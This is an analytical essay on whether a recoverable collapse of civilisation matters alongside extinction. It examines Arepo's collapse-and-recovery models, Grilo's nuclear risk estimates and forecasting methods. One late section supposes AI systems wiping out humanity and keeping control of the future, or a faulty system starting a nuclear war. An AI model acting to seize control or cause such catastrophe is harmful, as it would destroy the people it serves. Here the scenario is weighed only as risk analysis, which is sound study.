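We can also put the figures into the dominance condition. F is 0.48, and F1, for a collapse to a preindustrial state, is 0.77, so c × 0.77 exceeds half of F when c is above about 0.31. If other kinds of collapse are ignored, a person who accepts Arepo's outputs should think that most failures involve a collapse only if the present time of perils has more than about a 31 per cent chance of ending in one. But the expected loss from one collapse is 0.56 times the loss from extinction, so collapse contributes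 more expected loss than direct extinction if it is more than about 1.8 times as likely.

### Odds that get worse

In the cyclical model, every future time of perils has the same odds. Arepo doubted this and proposed a "decay model", in which the probabilities depend on how many collapses have already happened. For example, useful coal might remain for the first successor civilization but not the second. The chance of success could also rise for a while if people who remembered a disaster handled dangerous technology more cautiously.

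How fast the odds of success decline from one attempt to the next affects what people should do now. If they decline quickly, humanity has only a few realistic attempts, so it would be better to save resources for the next civilisation than to hurry its recovery. A nuclear war would also be worse than a pandemic that killed as many people, because it would destroy things that successors could have used. If the odds decline slowly and success is unlikely on any one attempt, humanity may need hundreds of attempts. Lasting pollution that lowers the chance of success on each attempt by a few tenths of a percentage point could add up to a serious loss.

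A third version also tracks progress year by year within each time of perils, so it can include setbacks much smaller than a collapse. In one of Arepo's examples, a depression delays technology by ten years while the risk of collapse is 0.2 per cent a year. The delay adds about 2 percentage points to the chance of a collapse. If a collapse would reduce humanity's prospects by 20 per cent, the depression reduces them by about 0.4 per cent.

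The calculator based on this version needs about 65 inputs. Arepo ran it with pessimistic and optimistic values, and David Denkenberger of ALLFED supplied his own:

| Inputs | Chance of becoming interstellar now | After a first fall to preindustrial technology | Cost of the fall, as a share of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arepo, simple calculator | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Arepo, pessimistic | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
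| Denkenberger | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Arepo, optimistic | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.17 |

(The calculator computed the last column before rounding the others.) Arepo said that the pessimistic values were closer to his best guess. The loss is well above zero in all four rows, but the estimates come from two people who had already thought a good deal about how collapse could damage the future. Someone who expected successors to do as well as us could enter values that reduced the loss to zero.

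### Picking the low fruit

In 2025 Arepo set out a much simpler model of why the odds should decline. He compared civilisation to people who live on the apples of a very tall tree. They pick the lowest apples first and build longer ladders as they go. If they lose their ladders, they have to start again with no apples left on the low branches.

People use up some resources, such as fossil fuels and uranium, and scatter others. Phosphorus washes from farms into the sea, and much of the metal that people have refined could corrode into thinly spread particles within perhaps 500 years. Recycling also loses some metal. If each round loses 5 per cent, half is gone after about 13 rounds, or 130 years if people recycled everything once a decade. Scarcity also leads to more scarcity, because it slows a civilisation's progress and so prolongs the period in which it consumes resources at a high rate.

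Let r be the yearly risk that a civilisation in its time of perils destroys itself, and N the number of years it needs to get through that period. The chance of getting through without a collapse is (1 − r)^N. Arepo assumes that depletion multiplies the required time by a constant, which he calls friction, after each collapse. For the kth civilisation, counting ours as the first, the chance is

(1 − r)^(N × friction^(k − 1))

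Suppose N is 120 years. We have already survived 80 of them since 1945, so we have 40 to go. The table uses Arepo's formula and his three values for the yearly risk, with a column added for a successor that faces no friction:

| Yearly risk of collapse | Us, now | Successor, no friction | Successor, fourfold friction | Successor, sixteenfold friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 89% | 62% | 15% |
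| 0.3% | 89% | 70% | 24% | 0.3% |
| 1.6% | 52% | 14% | 0.04% | effectively 0 |

In the top row, the successor loses seven percentage points only because it has to live through the 80 years that we have already survived. Fourfold friction lengthens its time of perils from 120 years to 480, and it loses another 27 points. At sixteenfold friction, the time of perils lasts 1,920 years, and a collapse is almost as bad as extinction.

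Arepo also considered a milder friction of √2 (about 1.4), which gives a successor an 84 per cent chance in the top row. He wrote that the fourth civilisation would then be in the same position as a second one with fourfold friction, and the fifth in the same position as a second one with sixteenfold friction. By his formula these should be the fifth and the ninth, so mild friction lowers later civilisations' chances more slowly than he suggested.

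The formula gives the chance of getting through a single time of perils. A successor that fails may get another try, and this makes a large difference when friction is mild. Suppose that survivors always rebuild and that nobody dies out directly. With a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, we can multiply the chances of failure for the second civilisation, the third, the fourth and so on, which gives the probability F1 that none of them ever succeeds:

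| Friction | Second civilisation fails at its own attempt | All later civilisations fail (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 0 |
| 1.4 | 16% | 0.06% |
| 4 | 38% | 33% |
| 16 | 85% | 85% |

With friction of 1.4, humanity nearly always succeeds in the end, because several later civilisations also have a good chance. With fourfold friction, the third civilisation has only a 15 per cent chance and the fourth almost none, so humanity's eventual success depends almost entirely on the second.

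Over our remaining 40 years, c is about 3.9 per cent. With fourfold friction, c × F1 is about 1.3 per cent, so collapses dominate total risk unless direct extinction is more likely than that. With friction of 1.4 and certain recovery, c × F1 is only about one in 40,000. Friction is therefore the most important number in the argument, and Arepo thinks it extremely hard to estimate even to within orders of magnitude. He loosely based his values on how much energy different sources return for the energy invested in them. He associates fourfold friction with a world that still has a little fossil fuel and a good supply of nuclear power, and sixteenfold with one that relies mostly on solar power no more efficient than today's.

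### Salvage, scarcity and slower weapons

Arepo accepts that the inputs to all his models are guesses, but argues that grantmakers who spend only on preventing extinction rely on similar guesses without writing them down. He adds that forecasters usually do better when they split a large guess into smaller ones. These are good reasons to build the calculators, but an output such as 0.56 still isn't evidence about the world, and the most sceptical readers can always choose other inputs. Arepo concedes that the yearly risk and the friction might be too low for his argument to matter, but says he has seen nobody justify that assumption.

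Rodriguez and Carl Shulman have suggested that successors might rebuild as easily as we built, or more easily, because our civilisation would leave behind refined metal above ground and machines to copy. Arepo replies that these leftovers would help only once, while resource depletion gets worse with every collapse. He adds that most of them would be lost if rebuilding took more than a few centuries.

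The reply about timing is the better of the two. Rodriguez's estimates for rebuilding range from about a century to more than 30,000 years, and over most of that range the scrap would rust away before anyone could use it on an industrial scale. The reply about repeated depletion is weaker than it sounds. When friction is high, only the second civilisation has much chance of success, and it is also the one that inherits the scrap and blueprints. If these reduced its friction from 4 to 1.4, its chance of success would rise from 62 to 84 per cent, whatever happened to later civilisations.

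Rodriguez was not worried about fuel for a first recovery. In 2018 the world's largest coal mine, a surface mine in the United States, produced about twice as much coal as all of Britain did in 1850, and people could reach its coal without advanced machinery. Charcoal could supply some of the remaining fuel needed. But she too was much less sure that resources would last through many collapses. The two disagree mainly about how soon shortages would begin to cause harm.

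Michael Dickens, commenting on Arepo's essay, objected that the apple tree illustrates a different point from the one Arepo intended. Bare low branches make it harder to rebuild the long ladders, but people who have rebuilt them are as well off as before. In the terms used above, depletion would then lower R and leave G unchanged. Arepo agreed that the parable had this flaw. His formula avoids it by applying friction to the time of perils itself, but he then needs a reason why scarcity would still slow a society that already had modern technology. One possible reason is that a society that needed much more labour to get energy would have less left for settling other planets.

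Another problem is that the formula lengthens the time of perils without changing the danger in each year. Charlie Guthmann, another commenter, pointed out that scarcity might affect both. A society with few resources might have to become more sustainable and so less likely to collapse, or it might inherit nuclear weapons that still worked. Arepo thought it acceptable to treat the two as independent for now.

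The result depends heavily on this choice. If fourfold friction also cut the yearly risk to a quarter, because a poorer world developed weapons and got into crises more slowly, the successor's chance would be 89 per cent, the same as with no friction. If leftover weapons instead doubled the yearly risk to 0.2 per cent, its chance would be 38 per cent rather than 62. Arepo's argument works only if scarcity slows the escape from danger by a larger factor than it lowers the yearly risk. That seems plausible if escape means settling space, which takes a huge amount of energy, and the danger is an engineered virus that a small laboratory could make. It is less clear if the danger is a nuclear arsenal, which is also expensive.

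### Can the cycle go on for ever?

Bostrom sorted humanity's possible futures into four groups: extinction, recurrent collapse, a lasting plateau, and a "posthuman" condition radically different from ours. He thought an endless cycle of collapse and recovery unlikely, because whatever caused the collapses would have to be strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation, however well prepared, yet never strong enough to kill everybody. If each cycle has some chance of being the last, through either extinction or lasting success, the series will eventually end with probability one, unless that chance shrinks towards zero fast enough.

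Two examples show how the exception works. Suppose the chance of the cycle ending is 1/2 the first time, then 1/3, then 1/4, and so on. The probability that it survives n rounds is 1/(n + 1), which falls to zero, so the cycle is sure to end. If the chances are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, they shrink quickly enough that the cycle has a 50 per cent probability of never ending.

Arepo's formula falls under this exception whenever friction is above 1. The chance of success then shrinks so fast that humanity may go on rebuilding and collapsing forever without reaching the stars. With fourfold friction, a successor has a 33 per cent chance of doing so. The formula doesn't include extinction, which would stop the cycle. On the real Earth, the cycle would end at the latest when the planet becomes uninhabitable, which Arepo puts about 600 million years away. So on his account, humanity could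 have almost no chance of fulfilling its potential without any single event having destroyed that potential.

The argument so far assumes that existential security is possible. The philosopher David Thorstad shows how much depends on this assumption in *High risk, low reward*, a paper that Riley Harris summarised in 2023. In Thorstad's simplest model, every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction. Even if that risk is only 1 per cent, humanity can expect just 99 more centuries on average, and its chance of lasting a million years is about 2 in 10⁴⁴. Halving the risk for this century alone adds only half a century to the average, and eliminating it for this century adds one century. We can expect an astronomically large future only if the risk falls to a very low level and stays there.

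This is the case s = 0 in the recursion. Then d + c = 1, so F = d/(1 − c) = 1, and preventing a collapse can only postpone extinction. Arepo avoids this result by treating an interstellar civilisation as permanently safe. He suggests that users who doubt this multiply the calculator's answer by the chance that such a civilisation would be secure. If that chance were one half, humanity's prospects would fall from 0.52 to 0.26 now, and from 0.23 to 0.115 after a fall to preindustrial technology. Preventing either a collapse or an extinction would be worth half as much as before, but a collapse would still reduce humanity's prospects by 0.56 times as much as an extinction would.

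## How plausible must a single catastrophe be for a second to matter?

Grilo thought a single catastrophe had to be "somewhat plausible" before further ones could matter. He didn't put a number on this, but we can work one out once we decide which probabilities are too small to bother with. Call that cutoff ε. A double catastrophe then matters only if

p × q ≥ ε

If the catastrophes are independent and equally likely, q equals p, so p must be at least the square root of ε. Otherwise, p must be at least ε/q. Since q can't be higher than 1, p must always be at least ε.

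Suppose we ignore anything with less than a one in a million chance of starting in the next century:

| Chance of a second catastrophe after a first (q) | First catastrophe needed, per century | The same, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to p (independence, equal odds) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 100% | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million |

For a second catastrophe to matter, the first must therefore be a hundred times as likely if we square p as it must be if we take q to be 10 per cent.

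### How small is negligible?

People accept a one in a million chance of dying whenever they drive about 370 kilometres. Grilo has compared a chance of one in ten billion to about a second of driving. These comparisons are reasonable for a risk to one person, but extinction would kill about 8 billion people. A one in a million chance of extinction therefore means 8,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations.

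The right cutoff also depends on what else people could do with their money. Suppose a project costs C dollars and would remove a fraction f of the risk of a double catastrophe, which would cost V lives. If the best alternative saves b lives per dollar, the project is the better choice when f × pq × V is greater than C × b. The cutoff is therefore

ε = Cb / (fV)

For example, suppose a $10 million project might remove a tenth of the risk, while the same money could save 2,000 lives elsewhere. Then ε is one in 400,000 if V is the 8 billion people alive today, and one in 50 million if V is a trillion. Under independence, the minimum p is the square root of ε, or about one in 630 in the first case and one in 7,100 in the second. Valuing the future 125 times as highly therefore lowers the minimum p only about elevenfold.

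Any probability above zero matters if V is set large enough. Many people distrust arguments that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous number, and they may prefer to set a minimum ε regardless of the stakes. One in a million per century is a reasonable figure to test the published estimates against, but it has no special status.

### Grilo's estimate for nuclear war

Grilo estimates the probability of extinction through nuclear war at 5.93 × 10⁻¹² a year. This combines his estimate from past wars, 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴, with 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰, which he gets by multiplying his probabilities of a nuclear attack, a worldwide food shortage and extinction.

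He took the chance of an attack from the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users gave a 29 per cent chance that someone would detonate a nuclear weapon in war before 2050. That works out at 1.31 per cent a year, close to the historical rate of one year in 79. To estimate the chance of a food shortage, he ran a million simulations that varied the number of explosions, the share aimed at civilian targets and the soot each would send into the stratosphere. In 4.22 per cent of them, the world couldn't grow enough food for everyone even if people shared it equally.

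Grilo bases his one in a million chance that such a shortage kills everyone on the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. A commenter, Michael, objected that this is a species' risk in an ordinary year, not in a famine. If humans already faced that risk in ordinary years, using the same number for a famine would imply that nuclear war adds nothing to it. Grilo answered that people today are much safer than a typical mammal, and that a famine would raise our risk to that of a typical mammal.

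This is an analogy and isn't based on evidence about famines. Luke Oman, a co-author of research on nuclear winter, guessed that a war that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere would have a 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction. That is 10 to 100 times Grilo's figure, though Grilo pointed out that the shortages he considered begin at 84 million tonnes, a less severe case.

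Other critics doubted that anyone could justify such a small total. One asked whether Grilo could make 170 billion predictions on unrelated topics and expect to be wrong only once. Stephen Clare, who had written about the risk of a third world war, noted that the estimate from past wars implied one extinction in about 15 trillion years. He found this hard to reconcile with the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East and the existence of more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Grilo replied that intuition is a poor guide to such small risks, because nobody has needed to distinguish a yearly risk of 10⁻¹⁴ from one of 0.01 per cent. Both are far below a person's ordinary risk of dying in a given year.

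### Which average?

Grilo combined his two estimates with a geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. The arithmetic mean, half their sum, is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 47 times as high. A weighted average would match his result if it gave the nuclear estimate about 1 per cent of the weight and the estimate from past wars the other 99 per cent.

The two estimates also conflict. Nuclear war is one kind of war, so extinction from nuclear war can't be more likely than extinction from war in general. Someone who thinks each estimate has an even chance of being right should use their arithmetic mean, as in Ord and colleagues' formula for arguments that may be flawed.

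The case for geometric means is stronger when several people forecast the same event. Grilo quoted an example in which an outsider gives an event a 10 per cent chance, while an insider with private information gives it one in 1,000. If the insider's forecast were one in 10,000 instead, the arithmetic mean would stay at about 5 per cent, but the geometric mean of the odds would give a probability of 0.33 per cent rather than 1.04 per cent, so the insider's knowledge would affect the result. Grilo added that medians, which also limit the influence of extreme forecasts, had done better than arithmetic means on Metaculus. But he acknowledged elsewhere that there is very little formal evidence on how accurately people forecast events as rare as extinction.

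The forecasting group Samotsvety published probabilities for a range of disasters in 2024, mostly using geometric means of odds to combine its members' estimates. Three members estimated the chance that an alien invasion would kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years. Their estimates were one in 1,000, one in a million and one in 400 million. The geometric mean is about one in 700,000, and the arithmetic mean is about one in 3,000. The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on one forecaster, who may know something the others don't or may just be reluctant to write down a very small number.

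The choice matters even more for past wars. Grilo used the median yearly risk of extinction across his 100 best-fitting models, which was 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴. The arithmetic mean was 0.132 per cent, some 20 billion times higher. That comes to about 12 per cent over a century, easily enough for a double catastrophe to matter even under independence. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, favoured something close to the arithmetic mean. There are too few very large wars on record to give much evidence about which model is right, so he thought each model should keep roughly its initial weight.

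Grilo objected that a single extreme model could then outweigh dozens of others. He also calculated that, for the yearly extinction risk to be 0.0122 per cent, a war that killed at least a tenth of humanity in a year would need at least a 14.8 per cent chance of killing everyone, which he thought far too high. Clare, whose own method gave about that yearly risk, found this argument persuasive. He suggested that his estimate might be ten times too high, though a tenth of it would still be far above Grilo's.

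In *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024), Grilo repeated the exercise with conflicts from 1400 to 2000. The median yearly risk was zero and the arithmetic mean was 0.592 per cent, but about a twentieth of the models gave 5 per cent or more. At 5 per cent a year, humanity would have had less than a one in ten trillion chance of surviving those six centuries. Equal weights can't be right, because our survival has almost ruled out some of the models that raise the mean, though it is hardly evidence against a model with a yearly risk of 0.01 per cent. The best choice is an arithmetic mean weighted by how well each model fits both the wars and our survival.

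Even that method requires judgement. Grilo got roughly Clare's figure of 0.012 per cent a year when he fitted a power law to nearly half of the years in the record, but 9 × 10⁻¹² when he used only the deadliest 5 per cent of years. He preferred the lower figure because he thought the deadliest years were the most relevant to extinction. The death tolls are also uncertain. Peter Brecke, who compiled them, guessed that the data include only 3 to 5 per cent of the deaths in 1400, and called this "not much better than a wild-assed guess". Grilo's correction for missing deaths multiplies the toll of the Thirty Years' War by about twelve, which makes its years the deadliest in the record, ahead of both world wars.

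### Would another intelligent species evolve?

Grilo estimated a 0.0513 per cent chance that no intelligent species would ever replace humans after a repeat of the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Humans appeared about 66 million years after that impact, so he took 66 million years as the average time evolution would need. He assumed an exponential distribution, in which success is equally likely in any year however long the wait has been. He also assumed the Earth would stay habitable for another billion years. The chance of no successor is then e^(−1000/66), or about one in 4 million.

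Denkenberger pointed out that a billion years would bring more impacts. Grilo then assumed that these also come every 66 million years on average, which gives evolution an even chance of succeeding before the next one. He concluded that the expected wait doubles to 132 million years:

e^(−1000/132) ≈ 0.0513%

The doubling doesn't follow from his assumptions. If a successor and an impact each take 66 million years on average, one or the other arrives after an average of 33 million. A successor takes two such rounds on average, so the expected wait is still 66 million years. In an exponential model, evolution makes no partial progress for an impact to set back. Real evolution does build on what came before, so a longer wait is sensible, but the model doesn't justify making it exactly twice as long.

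Arepo thought the Earth would become uninhabitable for intelligent life much sooner, in 100 to 500 million years. With Grilo's 132-million-year wait, the chance of no successor is 2.3 per cent if 500 million years remain and 47 per cent if only 100 million do. Arepo also suggested that human intelligence might be an evolutionary accident. On one theory, it developed through sexual selection, as a trait that attracted mates, and might never appear again. A 10 per cent credence that it would never reappear puts the chance of no successor at 10 per cent or more.

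Grilo answered that there is little data to test such theories, so he gave more weight to how long the transition took last time. That is a single case, and it has the same observer bias as the record of past disasters, which Grilo said he was ignoring. His starting point also matters, because animals had existed for over 500 million years before the only known technological species appeared. If the average wait is 500 million years, the chance of no successor within a billion years is about 14 per cent.

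None of this raises Grilo's estimate to the threshold. His yearly risk of nuclear extinction adds up to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ over a century, which is 1,700 times too low even if it were certain that no successor would appear. The dispute matters more to someone who puts the risk of extinction at one in 1,000 per century. Using Grilo's figure for the chance of no successor, the risk of extinction with no successor is then about one in 2 million, which is below the threshold. If the chance of no successor is 10 per cent, the risk is one in 10,000, which is above it.

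### Other estimates of a single catastrophe

Between June and October 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, to estimate the risks to humanity. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the main results. The table sets them beside other estimates, which differ in the event, the period and the method:

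| Source | Event | Period | Method | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grilo | Extinction through nuclear war | Any one year, 2025–2050 | Geometric mean of two models | 5.93 × 10⁻¹² |
| Grilo | Climatic effects of nuclear war kill half of humanity | Before 2050 | Fitted distribution of famine deaths | 3.29 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from any cause | A century from about 2020 | Personal judgement | 1 in 6 |
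| Tournament superforecasters | Extinction | By 2100 | Median forecast | 1% |
| Tournament superforecasters | Catastrophe | By 2100 | Median forecast | 9% |
| Tournament experts | Extinction | By 2100 | Median forecast | 6% |
| Tournament experts | Catastrophe | By 2100 | Median forecast | 20% |
| Samotsvety | War directly kills over a million people in one year | Ten years from 2024 | Geometric mean of odds | 23% |
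| Arepo | Collapse of civilisation | One year | Others' estimates and past near misses | 0.1%, 0.3% or 1.6% |

Ord's total of one in six includes one in ten for AI, one in 30 for engineered pandemics and one in 1,000 for nuclear war. According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, he told readers to take the numbers as showing the right order of magnitude, not as precise. In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord thought the danger from climate change had fallen and that from nuclear war had risen since he wrote *The Precipice*, with a more mixed picture for pandemics and AI.

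An existential catastrophe, in Ord's sense, destroys humanity's long-term potential for good. His figures leave out collapses that humanity would recover from, so they can't be used directly as p for a recoverable collapse. Arepo noticed that Ord rates nuclear war far below engineered pandemics as an existential risk, presumably not because he thinks a nuclear catastrophe is far less likely. Arepo inferred that Ord regards extinction as the main way humanity could lose that potential.

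In the tournament, extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained, and catastrophe meant that more than a tenth of humanity died within five years. Some participants thought that even if a nuclear war made extinction inevitable, at least 5,000 people would survive until 2100. Their forecasts of extinction would then exclude a slow decline that led to extinction after 2100, including one completed by a second disaster.

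Grilo thought the tournament had greatly overestimated the risk of nuclear extinction. The superforecasters' yearly estimate up to 2050 was about 600,000 times his own. He suspected that people tend to choose probabilities between 1 and 99 per cent for events they don't understand. That may explain some of the gap, but the superforecasters' total estimate by 2050 was 0.01 per cent, well below that range.

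### Extinction is the wrong number to square

The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4 per cent and that of nuclear extinction at 0.074 per cent. Squaring the extinction figure gives about one in 1.8 million, just below the cutoff, while squaring the catastrophe figure gives one in 625, far above it. Estimating the chance that civilisation falls twice requires a probability between these two forecasts, because a recoverable collapse is worse than the tournament's catastrophe but less bad than extinction.

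A disaster that kills a tenth of humanity need not bring down civilisation. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about a fifth of the world's people, though over decades. Neither ended civilisation worldwide. Samotsvety's threshold of a million deaths is even further from collapse. It amounts to about one person in 8,000, and the group counted four pandemics in the past century that passed it.

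But a second catastrophe can matter even if very few catastrophes become collapses. The superforecasters put the probability of a catastrophe from any cause at 9 per cent. If q is 10 per cent, the threshold is met when at least one in 9,000 catastrophes leads to a recoverable collapse. Under independence with equal odds, about one in 90 would have to do so.

Grilo's own figures come close to the threshold. He puts the chance that the climatic effects of nuclear war kill half of humanity before 2050 at 3.29 × 10⁻⁶, about 20,000 times his estimate for nuclear extinction over the same period. At the same rate, the chance over a century would be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. If such a famine always caused a recoverable collapse and q were 10 per cent, the probability of a double catastrophe would be slightly above one in a million.

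He would probably reject the first of those conditions. He has argued that the largest first strike any country could launch would destroy at most about 65,000 square kilometres, or 3.4 per cent of the world's urban area. That is evidence against bombs flattening industry everywhere, but it is less relevant to industries that depend on one another. A reviewer of his post mentioned power grids, fuel supplies and the financial system, all of which could fail far from any explosion.

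Arepo's rates for collapse are much higher. He started from estimates cited by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley in an essay on government spending. The estimates were 0.02 to 0.38 per cent a year for nuclear war, about 0.1 per cent for a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, and 0.07 per cent for an AI catastrophe, for a total of 0.19 to 0.55 per cent. Arepo thought some of these might be too high as rates of collapse, and settled on 0.1 and 0.3 per cent.

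His highest rate, 1.6 per cent, comes mainly from Cold War near misses. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. In the same crisis, only one of three officers on a Soviet submarine refused to approve a nuclear launch. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, declined to report what turned out to be a false alarm. Arepo assigned rough odds to each event and calculated a 35 per cent chance that the world would have avoided nuclear war since 1945. That implies an annual risk of 1.3 per cent, which he raised to 1.6 per cent to allow for other near misses and other kinds of disaster.

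This last rate is too high to be the rate of collapse. It exceeds Grilo's 1.31 per cent for the use of even one nuclear weapon, and a war started by a submarine's torpedo in 1962 might not have ended industry worldwide. Arepo's lowest rate is easier to defend. If q is 10 per cent, that rate could be 10,000 times too high and the probability of a double catastrophe would still reach one in a million per century.

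### What leaving out AI does

Grilo's very low estimates exclude transformative AI. He put the yearly risk of extinction from AI at one in 100,000 for the years 2025 to 2050, about 1.7 million times his figure for nuclear war. He started with one in a million, again based on the lifespan of mammal species, because AI might displace humans as a new species displaces an old one. He then raised it tenfold after considering AI more specifically.

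Over a century, one in 100,000 a year comes to one in 1,000, the threshold under independence. But squaring it would make little sense. Grilo thinks that if AI wiped out humanity, it would probably keep control of the future, so no new species would take humanity's place. He also doubts that such a future would necessarily be worthless. In Arepo's calculators, a user who values the AI systems as much as humans can count their takeover as a step towards interstellar civilization, while one who expects them to create nothing of value should count it as direct extinction.

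Leaving AI out of the second catastrophe is harder to justify. A successor that regained today's technology could also develop AI. If it faced Grilo's yearly risk from AI for a century, q would be about one in 1,000 instead of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. On his figures, the probability of a double catastrophe would then be about 6 × 10⁻¹³, which is more than a million times the result of squaring but still negligible.

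Other forecasters' totals fall much less when we remove AI. Ord's remaining risks add up to about 9 per cent. In the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 2 per cent and AI specialists at 12. Without AI, their totals fall from 9 and 20 per cent to roughly 7 and 8, although subtracting medians is only a rough guide. Most of the gap between Grilo and the others must therefore come from risks other than AI. One is engineered disease, which Ord put at one in 30. Grilo gave no separate figure for it in his reply to Arepo.

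It is also not always clear what excluding AI means. Samotsvety counted an event under every heading that applied, so if an army used a biological weapon invented by AI in a third world war, the event would count under AI, biological weapons and war.

Arepo accepts that AI could make repeated collapse irrelevant, but only if three things are true. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, would have to arrive within little more than a decade of 2025, when he was writing. It would also have to drive humanity extinct if it went wrong, and solve all our other problems if it went well. But a hostile or faulty system might cause a collapse with survivors by starting a nuclear war or shutting down communications, and a helpful one might only speed up ordinary life, including its dangers.

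Someone could think each of these conditions likely and still doubt that all three hold. If each has a 70 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is 34 per cent. That leaves a 66 per cent chance that repeated collapse still matters, so p would need to be only about one and a half times as high to reach the same threshold.

Michael Dickens doubted that other catastrophes could do more harm than AI even if AGI took longer than a decade, and asked for explicit modelling. Arepo gave a rough calculation that assumed a 1 to 2 per cent yearly risk of a catastrophe short of extinction, which he said would add up to 20 to 35 per cent over 10 to 20 years. He also assumed that such a catastrophe would reduce humanity's prospects by at least 10 per cent. The expected loss is then 2 to 3.5 per cent, which he placed between the more cautious and the most pessimistic estimates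 of AI risk. The lower end should be about 1 per cent, because a 1 per cent yearly risk adds up to only about 10 per cent in ten years.

AI also affects the cutoff ε, by giving funders something else to spend money on. Grilo calculated that the extinction risk from AI, per dollar already spent on reducing it, was about 60 million times that from nuclear war. This relied partly on an estimate that the world spends some $4 billion a year on nuclear risk, against $114 million on AI safety in 2023. A commenter, Johannes, replied that the nuclear figure was a guess and that philanthropists gave only about $30 million of it. Correcting this would reduce the ratio by a factor of 35 or more, but most of the ratio comes from Grilo's estimates of the two risks. Grilo expected the cost-effectiveness of the best grants in the two fields to differ by a factor much smaller than 60 million.

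Carl Shulman agreed with Grilo that nuclear war was unlikely to cause extinction directly and that AI deserved more attention, but he thought Grilo had missed most of the long-term danger. A war that ruined the NATO countries could leave China dominant just as people were building powerful AI, and so make a permanent dictatorship more likely. One recoverable disaster could then be enough to lose the future, without a second collapse.

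Grilo replied that he wouldn't be surprised if the chance of nuclear war leading to a permanent dictatorship through AI this century was below one in 100 million. This is hard to reconcile with the forecasts he used elsewhere, which imply about a 3 per cent chance of a war with more than 1,000 nuclear explosions before 2050. For his figure to be right, the chance of such a war leading to that outcome would have to be below about one in 3 million.
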